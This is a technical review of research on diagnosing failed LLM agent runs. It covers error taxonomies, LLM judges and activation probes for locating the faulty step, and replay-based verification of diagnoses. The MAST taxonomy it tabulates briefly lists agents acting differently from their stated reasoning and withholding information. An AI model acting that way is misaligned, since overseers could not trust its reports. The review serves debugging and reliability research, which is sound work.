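A developer who has found the faulty step still has to decide what to change. An agent that misreads a delivery date needs a different fix from one that never asks for the order number, even if both issue the wrong refund. Researchers have therefore sorted the errors in annotated traces into types. Three of these classifications, TRAIL, MAST and AgentRx, count errors differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

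### Three ways of sorting errors

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) lists every error in a run, whether or not it affected the result. It covers 148 OpenTelemetry traces from two agent systems, one that answers research questions and one that fixes software issues. Four annotators read the model and tool spans in order and recorded each error's span, type, evidence and impact (low, medium or high). They found 841 errors, about 5.7 per trace, in 575 of the 1,987 spans.

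The errors fall into three groups:

- **Reasoning:** inventing facts, misreading a tool's output, choosing the wrong tool, formatting output badly or ignoring an instruction.
- **Planning and coordination:** losing track of earlier information, repeating tool calls needlessly or drifting from the goal.
- **Execution:** missing access keys, rate limits, timeouts and similar faults.

Badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%, while execution errors were rare. The 42% should be read with caution because Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors, and because about 44% of the errors of these two types had low impact. In one of them, the agent printed the first 20 characters of a file listing instead of the first 20 entries.

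MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, describes whole runs by teams of agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it from 150 traces that human experts had read. They then used an LLM judge to label more than 1,600 traces from seven systems. The 14 failure modes, with their shares of all the failures, are:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
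| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), ignoring the agent's assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
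| Task verification (23.5%) | Checking the result wrongly (9.1%), checking it incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

AgentRx gives each failed run a single cause, the one behind its critical failure. Barke and colleagues developed the list of causes from the runs themselves. Three annotators read runs from three settings, wrote a short description of each failure, and merged similar descriptions until new runs revealed no new kinds of failure. They then applied the resulting nine causes unchanged to 45 more runs from MAST and Who&When to check whether the categories worked elsewhere.

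This table gives the percentage of failed runs with each cause:

| Cause of the critical failure | Retail (τ-bench, 39 runs) | Cloud incidents (Flash, 42) | Web and files (Magentic-One, 44) | Mixed (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Broke an instruction or left the plan | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Invented, altered or omitted information | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
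| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Lacked information the task required | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had no tool for the request | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Hit a safety filter or access restriction | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| Hit a system failure, such as an unreachable service | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Made a malformed tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

### Most critical failures raise no software error

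Misreading a tool's output accounts for 20.5% to 34.1% of the critical failures. In one retail run, the agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options, but the tool's response contradicted that count. Malformed tool calls, which software can detect easily, account for at most 2.2%.

Only the last three causes in the table normally leave an explicit signal, such as a refusal or an error message. They account for about 19 of the 170 runs, or 11%. The share is lowest in retail, at 2.6%, and highest in Magentic-One, at nearly 23%. A search for error flags would probably miss the critical step in the other 89% of runs.

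Tool failures are still common in traces, but agents overcome many of them. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) studied errors that did not individually decide the outcome of a run. The most common type, at 24.5%, was failed tool use, which includes timeouts, blocked calls and unusable output. The comparison with AgentRx is rough because the agents and tasks differ, but a developer who looks only for error flags may find mostly errors that the agent overcame.

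### How the mix depends on the task

Missing information caused 33.3% of the critical failures in retail and none in Magentic-One. Retail customers often reveal details over several messages, so the agent has to know when to ask for them. Magentic-One's benchmark questions normally contain everything the agent needs.

Safety filters and access restrictions show the opposite pattern, with 20.5% in Magentic-One and none in retail. Magentic-One's agents browse the open web, where sites can require a login or block automated visitors. Some of its runs also ended when a content filter blocked a model call, so a different filter could change this percentage even if the agents stayed the same.

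*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) shows even less overlap between the three systems it compares. Incorrect code was the most common failure in AutoGen-Code (48.3%) and SWE-Agent (46.2%), but it never occurred in RCLAgent, which mostly failed by missing a critical trace or querying metrics incorrectly.

Agents that carry out research projects typically fail by noticing a problem and not correcting it. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), this was the most frequent of 45 failure patterns and appeared in 82.5% of 800 analyses. Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of all recorded failures. Checks copied from a retail agent would give little protection against a research agent's main weakness.

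### Where errors fall and how they spread

Decisive errors often come early in coding runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of agents that work through the command line. The median run had 27 steps, counting one round of reasoning and action as a step. In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, and the run could no longer be recovered by about step 12. In runs with a visible sign of trouble, the first sign appeared at a median of about step 16.

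The "point of no recovery" is the step after which the agent did not recover. Nobody reran the steps to see whether it could have. This point usually came soon after the decisive error. In 39% of runs they were the same step, although in 239 runs they were more than ten steps apart.

One run shows how a small error spreads. At step 2, the agent tried to move into a code repository with the `cd` command. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and the software reported that the folder was not a repository. A developer who started from that message would have to go back 21 steps to find the cause.

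Errors also spread between agents. In one Magentic-One run, the planning agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and based its plan on that assumption. The most conspicuous event in the trace was a content filter blocking a model call at step 51, but this was not the source of the failure.

The position of the faulty step also depends on how researchers define it. TraceElephant's labels for Magentic-One mostly fall early in the run, but when Barke and colleagues ran their automatic method, AgentRx, on MAST's traces, it placed Magentic-One's critical failures later. This may be partly because the runs are different, but AgentRx also doesn't count early errors from which the system recovers.

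### Errors from which agents recover

Successful runs also contain errors. Of the 610 successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% recovered from at least one error. Huang and colleagues found errors in 54.3% of successful runs by teams of agents and in 75.2% of failed ones. They used an LLM judge, which missed some errors that human reviewers found in a small sample, so the true figures may be higher.

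They also recorded what happened after each of 3,044 errors:

| What happened next | Share |
|---|---|
| The same agent corrected the error | 20.3% |
| The same agent found another way to continue | 14.3% |
| A managing agent changed course | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired the error | 1.4% |
| The error stayed in the run unresolved | 17.6% |
| Other, such as a simple retry or an action with no effect | 36.6% |

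Agents without a managing role rarely corrected one another's errors. Unresolved errors made up 23% of the errors in successful runs and 17% of those in failed runs, so an unresolved error in a trace may have done no harm.

An agent's response to an error message may be more informative than the message itself. In the coding runs, visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one such signal in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs before recovery became impossible. Part of this gap comes from the method, because agents in failed runs often had very little time to respond before that point.

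In 24% of the failed runs, the agent responded to an error but misdiagnosed it, and spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps taken after recovery had become impossible.

### Matching error types to repairs

AgentRx includes yes-or-no questions for each cause, such as whether the tool's output contradicts the agent's reasoning. Questions like these help a developer move from a suspicious step to a repair:

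| Type of error | What to look for in the trace | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misread output | A number or claim in a model's response that conflicts with an earlier tool result | Return fewer, clearly labelled fields; do counts and date comparisons in code |
| Missing information | A required detail that appears nowhere in the input, followed by an action instead of a question | Tell the agent when to ask; make the tool reject incomplete requests |
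| Invented fact or unchecked assumption | A file path, value or belief with no source in the earlier steps | Require a check before the agent relies on it, such as confirming the current folder |
| Broken instruction | A skipped, reordered or forbidden action, although the rule was in the model's input | Enforce the rule in the tool or the workflow |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends citations and grounding checks against invented facts, retries and fallback tools for tool errors, and a fixed limit on repetition for endless loops.

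The trace of the late refund doesn't show whether the agent misread the tools' output or broke an instruction, but a date check inside `issue_refund` would prevent the refund in either case. A developer can therefore sometimes choose a fix without knowing the exact cause.

Researchers have tested few repairs of this kind. Cemri and colleagues tried two on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesign that added a check against the overall task raised it by 15.6 points. Both versions used the same model as before, so at least some of the failures came from how the team was set up.

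Broad error categories are often too vague to suggest a fix. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a method that groups failures by what the agent was doing when it went wrong. Of 961 failures, 264 fell into the conventional category "incomplete", but the method split them into 163 groups. Among all 961 failures, one group contained agents that transferred a customer to a human colleague and then skipped the required closing actions. In another, agents that had to produce a JSON file kept researching until the run ended. Both could be called incomplete work, but the first needs a closing checklist and the second needs a limit on research time.

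A repair can also be too narrow. Huo and colleagues point out that vague feedback gives the agent too little to improve on, while very specific feedback may not prevent related failures. For example, telling the agent to refuse a refund for order 8841 would fix one test, but the agent could still approve any other late refund.

### How well the categories apply elsewhere

The AgentRx samples are small. The 33.3% for missing information in retail is 13 of 39 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 49%. A difference of a few points between two columns could easily be chance, but the gap between 13 runs in retail and none in Magentic-One is much too large to be chance.

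Many of the traces also come from old models. The AgentRx retail runs used GPT-4o, and the agents in TRAIL used o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Formatting errors in particular may be less common in newer models. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 made far fewer errors than the other models it compared, and that most of GPT-5.4's errors were in reasoning rather than tool use. However, the study's software identified reasoning errors by searching for phrases such as "let me correct", so it would miss any the agent never acknowledged.

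Incorrect verification was still a problem in models released in the second half of 2025. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, 66% of failed runs contained an incorrect verification, compared with 14% of successful runs. The gap was also large for the other two models.

The categories don't correspond exactly across studies. Zhao and colleagues attribute only 4.4% of decisive errors to misread output, far below the AgentRx figures, but 30.7% to false premises. In one false-premise error, the computer returned `sudo: not found`, which means that the `sudo` program isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the required folder in the wrong place. Under AgentRx, this could equally count as a misread tool output, so at least some of the gap comes from differences in how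 the studies label errors.

Developers report types of failure that benchmark traces may lack. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts problems that agent developers reported on GitHub into 65 types, and about 63% of the reported failures belong to types with no MAST equivalent. Some MAST categories also don't apply to every system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that loss of the shared conversation history can't occur when each agent keeps its own private context.

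*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams build error categories from their own traces, with separate categories for failures that need different measurements or investigations. Its method starts with at least 100 traces, but nobody has tested whether that number is enough, and no controlled study shows that the method makes agents more reliable.

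## How well can a language model find the faulty step in a trace?

Experts who labelled the datasets described above spent 20 to 27 minutes on each failed run. An LLM judge can read the same trace in seconds for a few cents. In 2025, the judge's choice of step was little better than a guess. The best recent models identify the labelled step in about half of short runs and two-fifths of long ones. A developer can use the model's answer to decide where to start reading, but still has to check it.

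### The three basic methods

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of presenting a Who&When run to a judge. In the whole-log method, the judge receives the task and the complete log in one prompt, then names the responsible agent and the faulty step. In the step-by-step method, the judge reads one more step at a time and marks whether it contains a mistake, and the search stops at the first step marked as faulty. In binary search, the judge picks the half of the log that seems to contain the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats until one step is left.

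With GPT-4o as the judge, the best agent accuracy was 53.5% and the best step accuracy was 14.2%. These two figures come from different methods. The whole-log method was best at naming the agent, and the step-by-step method was best at naming the step. This table averages the results with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs | Tokens per long run |
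|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

The 126 short runs come from Captain-Agent and the 58 long ones from Magentic-One. The headline figures weight the two groups equally despite their different sizes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole log to compare the agents, but loses track of individual steps in so much text. The step-by-step judge names a faulty step before it can see whether the system recovered. It also depended heavily on being given the correct answer to the task, without which its step accuracy on short runs fell from 25.5% to 15.3%.

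Combining two methods raised step accuracy on long runs to 12.3%. The whole-log judge chose the agent, and the step-by-step judge then checked only that agent's steps, using about 149,000 tokens per run in total. In the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three basic methods scored close to zero.

The judges were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three methods most often attributed failures to Magentic-One's web-browsing agent, as did the annotators. A team could therefore learn which agent needs attention even if many individual diagnoses are wrong. However, almost any method will attribute many failures to an agent that takes many of the steps.

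Deshpande and colleagues set a harder task in TRAIL, where a judge must find every error in a trace and give its location and type. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score in 2025, at 11%. This score isn't comparable with step accuracy, because TRAIL's traces contain nearly six errors on average and a correct location with the wrong type doesn't count.

### What newer models score

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five more recent commercial models on part of Who&When:

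| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The newer models do far better than chance. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* calculates that a random guess would be right 12.1% of the time in the short runs and 5.1% in the long ones. These figures are slightly higher than the roughly 11% and 3% implied by the average lengths of 9 and 29 steps, because the paper averages the odds for each run and guessing is easier in the shorter ones.

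The test was small. The percentages fit 63 short runs and 28 long ones, which would make the best results 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 40% to 64% on short runs and 24% to 58% on long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by only one long run, so there are too few runs to rank the best models. Many of the labels on long runs are also doubtful, so even a perfect judge might score well below 100%.

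Better models have helped some methods much more than others. *DeFA* reports new tests of the three basic methods on all 184 runs, using GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max:

| Method | GPT-4o in 2025, all runs pooled | Three models in 2026 | 2026 models, one step off allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | about 10% | 15–18% | 46–47% |
| Step by step | about 16% | 22–27% | 41–42% |
| Binary search | about 16% | 32–38% | 45–50% |

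Binary search is now the best of the three at naming the exact step. But if a neighbouring step also counts as correct, the whole-log method does about as well. This may be because a judge reading the whole log often finds the right event but miscounts the steps, or because it confuses the mistake with the step just before or after it.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Ma and colleagues, who developed DoVer, raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24% by changing the prompt. Before paying for a larger model, a team whose judge does badly should check whether the prompt clearly explains what counts as the faulty step and how the steps are numbered.

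### Checking a run against generated rules

Barke and colleagues give the judge more to work with. Their method, AgentRx, looks for broken rules in the run first, then asks a judge which violation explains the failure. It has five stages:

1. The software converts the log into a common format, with numbered steps and standard fields for the agent, the tool and the content. Logs from different agent systems can then go through the same checks.
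2. A language model writes *constraints*, which are rules that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tool definitions and any policy document. Others come from the task and what has happened in the run so far.
3. Each constraint has a *guard*, a condition that determines whether the rule applies at a particular step. If it doesn't apply, the software skips the check.
4. If the rule applies, the software checks it with code or, when the rule needs interpretation, asks a language model. It saves each violation in a log with the step number and the evidence.
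5. A judge reads the task, the run, the violation log and a checklist of possible causes, then names the critical step and its cause. It can disregard a violation that seems harmless or mistaken.

For the late refund, a suitable guard would be "this step requests `issue_refund`", and the rule would be that the time since delivery must not exceed the return window. The software would skip the first two model calls and record a violation at the third, with "45 days" and "30-day window" as evidence. In the retail run where the agent miscounted the T-shirt options, AgentRx generated a constraint that recounted them from the tool's response.

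On retail runs, AgentRx had a step accuracy of 42.7%, compared with 18.8% for the Who&When method as Barke and colleagues adapted it to their data. A plain judge that used the same model, GPT-5, but received no violation log scored 29.9%, so nearly half of AgentRx's lead over the adapted method doesn't come from the constraints.

| Runs | Plain judge | Best version of AgentRx | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
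| Retail (39) | 29.9% | 42.7% | 12.8 |
| Cloud incidents (42) | 80.2% | 82.5% | 2.3 |
| Web and files, Magentic-One (44) | 32.6% | 36.4% | 3.8 |
| Mixed (45) | 51.9% | 61.5% | 9.6 |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% for AgentRx over earlier work, but its average relative improvement over their own plain judge is about 19%. The 19% figure is slightly generous because the table uses whichever version of AgentRx scored best on each kind of run. The high scores on cloud incidents are also less impressive because the median run there has only three steps.

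On Magentic-One, the gain is fewer than two runs out of 44. However, the extra evidence did bring the wrong answers closer to the marked step. In one version, the average distance fell from 22.5 steps to 12.4.

The gain was largest in retail, perhaps because it was the only one of the first three settings with a written policy to generate rules from. But in the version that Barke and colleagues analysed by cause, AgentRx never correctly identified missing information, the most common cause of failure in retail. Rules of this kind work best when one part of the trace contradicts another, and an agent's failure to ask a question may not create a contradiction.

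The full version of AgentRx writes new constraints at every step. A cheaper version writes them all at once after reading the whole run. It costs $0.18 per run, about 81% of which pays for writing the constraints, while the plain judge costs $0.05. The cheaper version also reached 42.7% on retail runs, but it scored 50.4% on the mixed set, slightly below the plain judge. A team should compare the cheaper version with a plain judge on its own failures before paying more than three times as much.

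A violation log can also point the judge to the wrong step. In the Magentic-One run that went wrong because a PDF was never downloaded, AgentRx highlighted a later block by the content filter, and the judge named that block as the cause.

### Following an error back to its source

A judge is less likely to pick a late symptom as the faulty step if it is given the earlier information each step used. The parent links in a trace don't record which information that was, so several newer methods have a language model infer it from the text.

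*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first gives a model the question, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, and has it describe what a correct run should have involved. The model doesn't see the intermediate steps at this stage, so the agents' faulty reasoning can't influence the description. It then summarises the run in blocks and picks out suspicious steps.

The model then labels the relationship between pairs of suspicious steps. The later step might build on the earlier one, correct it, repeat it or introduce a new error. The search drops steps whose effects were corrected or never used. For the three strongest candidates, the model judges whether the error began there and predicts whether fixing that step would have made the run succeed. Nobody reruns the agents to test this prediction. Finally, the model compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

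The best step accuracy was 46.0% on short runs, using MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% on long runs, using DeepSeek V3.2. With the same models, CHIEF, an earlier method that also traces dependencies, scored 37.3% and 10.3%. The summaries contributed the most. In tests with a smaller model, removing them lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on short runs and 5.0 on long ones. The description of a correct run helped only on short runs. Even when answers up to five steps off count as correct, the method succeeds on only about half of the long runs.

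*DeFA* describes a similar search that maps the whole run before looking for suspicious steps. The map links each tool request to its result, and each piece of information to the later steps that use it. A model then marks possible errors and traces how their effects spread, and a final judge picks the faulty step from among the steps involved. In long runs, the model reads one segment in full and summaries of the others.

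In one example, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. The browsing agent retrieved one ranking table at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table. At step 19, the system reported five shared films instead of six. Someone who read only step 19 would see the wrong number but not its cause. The judge could use the link from step 12 to step 16 to compare the table with the agent's list and find the missing film.

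This method identified the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of all 184 runs, depending on the model. AgentRx scored 36% to 40% in the same tests. The links seem to account for much of the improvement. When the researchers hid them from the final judge but kept the same candidate steps and evidence, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

Accuracy was still low on long runs, at 17.2% for runs of 33 to 130 steps, compared with 45.8% for runs of 11 to 32 steps. In about 17% of all runs, the search discarded the marked step before the final judge made its choice.

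A diagnosis can still be useful when it misses the exact step. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the diagnoses to improve an agent's written instructions for editing spreadsheets. They took an existing improvement system and replaced only its failure analysis with their own. Accuracy on 100 new tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points across four setups, with the largest gain from 63% to 78%.

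### Why scores on planted errors are higher

Judges do much better on the planted errors in Who&When Pro, which, according to *ReCast*, includes only errors that turned a successful run into a failed one. On 300 of its text runs, *DeFA*'s method named the right step up to 80.3% of the time, and the simple whole-log method scored 68% to 72%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because scores on them are close to the maximum.

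Some of these high scores may come from patterns left by the way the errors were inserted. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the insertion method caused the recorded reasoning to stop immediately after the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on these labels, scored 58.8%.

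Xu and Gao then trained small models on the labels. These models scored between 99.7% and 100%, but their scores had little to do with understanding the errors. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. On the same test, the two commercial models not trained on the labels lost 4 and 9 points.

This problem also affects another system in Who&When Pro. A simple word-based classifier found the planted step in 95.2% of that system's runs, even though it read each step's reasoning without comparing it with other steps. A judge should normally have to compare steps. For example, a claim that a book is ready to be placed is wrong only if an earlier step shows that the agent hasn't found it.

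Another dataset, AFTraj, contains both planted errors and natural ones, so it allows a direct comparison:

| Method | Planted errors (108) | Natural errors (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal activity | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The trained classifiers did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better. However, the two columns also differ in task type, since all the coding failures were planted and most tool-use failures were natural. Among tool-use failures alone, the classifiers' disadvantage on natural errors was much smaller and could have been due to chance. A team choosing a diagnostic method should therefore test it on real failures from its own agents.

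### Learning from failed runs without step labels

Collecting failed runs is easier than labeling their faulty steps. SOAP, the method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, therefore looks for patterns in runs known to have failed, without labels for the faulty steps. It uses a language model only to read the steps, and works with the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

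SOAP averages the activations for each step, which gives one list of numbers, or vector, per step. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns across many such vectors describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects some of these patterns and gives a high error score to a step that matches them poorly:

S(t) = 1 / (q(t) + ε)

Here, q(t) measures how strongly step t matches the selected patterns, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

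The step with the highest score may be a consequence of the error, such as a crash. SOAP therefore adds a second term:

S̃(i) = S(i) + γB(i)

B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much *attention* the model pays to step i as it reads them. Attention determines how much each earlier word influences the processing of a later one. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. In one run, an agent wrote code that looped over the result of a web search, but the search had returned nothing and the code crashed. The first score was highest for the crash report, but the correction moved the blame to the step before, where the agent had written the code.

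SOAP, using a model with 9 billion parameters, identified the step marked as faulty in 47.6% of short runs and 34.5% of long ones, taking less than a second per run. The best of six prompting methods with GPT-5 scored 25.3% on long runs. One of those methods scored 49.2% on short runs, slightly better than SOAP. These differences are uncertain because each test split had only 63 short runs or 29 long ones.

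SOAP still needs some labelled runs. The researchers used the labels on 20% of the runs (about 25 short and 12 long) to choose which patterns to use and how strong to make the correction. They also tried replacing the learned patterns with random ones and choosing the other settings again. Accuracy was still 33.3% on short runs and 25.3% on long ones, well above chance, so the learned patterns can explain only part of SOAP's success.

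Because SOAP scores every step, it can also produce a shortlist. The marked step was among the top five in 91% of short runs, but these runs have at most ten steps, so five steps make up at least half of each run. On long runs, the marked step was in the top five about half the time. Reading five steps instead of 50 would save a developer a lot of work, but the fault may not be among those five.

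### Do a model's activations contain a better answer than it gives?

Zheng and colleagues also used activations, but they trained a *probe* on labelled steps. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Theirs used the activations at the end of each step and learned to separate the steps marked as faulty from the others. On a new run, it scored every step and chose the one with the highest score.

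They tested seven small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The ranges in this table are for step accuracy across the seven:

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompting methods | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting, described below | 22–38% | 11–29% |

For every model, the probe beat the best prompt on short runs and equalled or beat it on long ones. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, meaning the model has information about the faulty step that its answer doesn't reflect.

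That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because only the probe, not the prompted models, learned from labelled examples. The probe could have learned where annotators tend to place their labels. In short runs, the marked step is on average the fourth of about nine, and activations usually contain information about a word's position in the text. A probe that picked early steps might therefore score well without detecting any mistakes. Zheng and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier that uses only the step's position. They also tested probes at two points in every layer of each model but do not explain how they chose the one to report, and that choice could have inflated the scores.

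Other results answer part of this objection. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* trained a similar probe and chose its layer without using the test runs. The probe scored 43.9% on short runs and 20.7% on long ones, so the choice of layer is probably not the main explanation.

Position is harder to rule out as an explanation for a probe's success. On AFTraj, Xu and Gao found that always choosing the fourth turn was right 25.8% of the time, while their probe scored 62.0%. Position alone couldn't account for that result, but most of the errors in the test were planted. The errors in Who&When are natural, and nobody has reported the same comparison there. An easy way to make it would be to train a classifier on only the step number and the length of the run, then test it on the same runs as the probe.

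Even if the probes do recognise mistakes, they don't outperform the best commercial models. The highest probe scores were 47.6% on short runs and 28.6% on long ones, compared with 52.4% and 39.3% for commercial models answering directly. Vendors of those models don't normally give customers access to the activations, so a team using a probe would need a separate open-weight model to read its traces. That could still be a cheap way to decide which steps a stronger judge should examine.

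Zheng and colleagues also tried to change the model's own answer. Their method, *grafting*, uses *attention heads*, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on. They identified the heads that most often focused on the step marked as faulty in training runs, and the heads that most influenced the model's answer. When the model diagnosed a new run, the software took a vote among the first group and adjusted the second group to favour the winning step.

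Grafting beat the best prompt for all seven models on both short and long runs, and it doesn't require knowing the correct step in a new run. But the researchers chose the first group of heads because they matched the labels, so grafting could have the same bias toward early steps as the probes.

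## Does changing the suspected step and running again confirm the diagnosis?

A diagnosis from a trace predicts that a different action at one step would have prevented the failure. A developer can test it with an *intervention*, which means changing that step and rerunning the agent to see whether the outcome changes. For the late refund, the developer would return to the third model call, change something there and let the agent continue. If the agent then refuses the refund, the diagnosis looks right. But one good rerun is weak evidence, because the agent might also have refused on a second try with nothing changed.

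### How to return to an earlier step

Rerunning the task from the beginning is a poor test of one step, because the agent may take a different path and never reach that step. Replay avoids this by keeping the earlier part of the run fixed.

SymTrace, the system in *Repair or Resample?*, replays recorded results up to the step being changed. It restarts the agents with the original task and settings, and intercepts every call to a model or tool. Before the chosen step, it compares each request with the recorded one, returning the recorded result if they match and stopping the replay if they don't. At the chosen step, it adds the edit and sends the request to the live model, and all results from then on are new.

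Another way is to save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the system's state, after every step and load the one the developer needs. Ma and colleagues added checkpoints to a group of agents that solve mathematics problems. Each checkpoint held the conversation so far, the agents' prompts and tools, and the model settings. One engineer did the work in a few days, with about a thousand lines of code and help from an AI coding tool. The job was easier because these agents had no files or web pages to restore.

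If the agent works in a simulation, the software can repeat the agent's recorded actions. Canale and Soulis do this in a simulated shop where the same action always has the same effect. Before making a change, they check that every observation matches the original, byte for byte.

Some tools let developers do all this by hand. AGDebugger, the subject of *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), lets a developer go back to an agent's message, edit it and resume the run. In a small user study, six people looked for errors in two failed runs, and eight others then tried to correct the agents by editing messages. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has checkpoints from which a developer can start a new branch, a feature called "time travel". With both tools, the developer has to choose the step and write the edit.

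### DoVer: testing a diagnosis automatically

In December 2025, Ma and colleagues adapted AGDebugger so that a language model could do this work. Their method, DoVer, has four stages:

1. A model splits the log into attempts, each of which starts with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it forms a hypothesis that names an agent, a faulty step and a reason.
3. It turns the hypothesis into an edit, either to the overall plan or to a message in which the managing agent instructs another agent.
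4. The software restores the run to that step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

Another model, GPT-5, then compares each rerun with the original. It checks whether the agents carried out the edit and how many milestones they reached, out of at most five taken from a human-written solution. These results determine the verdict on the hypothesis:

| Verdict | Rule |
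|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of the three reruns succeed. |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and get about one milestone further. |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and in at least two the agents carry out the edit without getting that much further. |
| Inconclusive | Anything else, often because the agents did not carry out the edit. |

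DoVer's success rate was 17.6% to 27.5% on web tasks and 49% on mathematics problems:

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, tasks used in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, other tasks from the easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
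| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The agents ran on GPT-4o, so newer agents might recover more often.

A refuted hypothesis can save a developer from fixing the wrong thing. In one run, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, although the agent had already opened that file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run still failed.

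Inconclusive results were common, at 29% to 67% on web tasks, but they can also be useful. In another run, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a research paper. The strategy may have been right, but the agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link. Ma and colleagues then added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, which allowed DoVer's edits to solve this case and two others.

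The 17.6% success rate is hard to interpret because the study reports no reruns from the same points without an edit. It includes two methods that generate a critique of the final answer and then a new answer, and neither corrected any of the 26 failed GAIA runs. But those methods started at the end of the run, when little could still change. When a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the edits instead of GPT-4o, 11.3% of reruns still succeeded, so either weak models can write useful edits or some of these runs would have succeeded without one.

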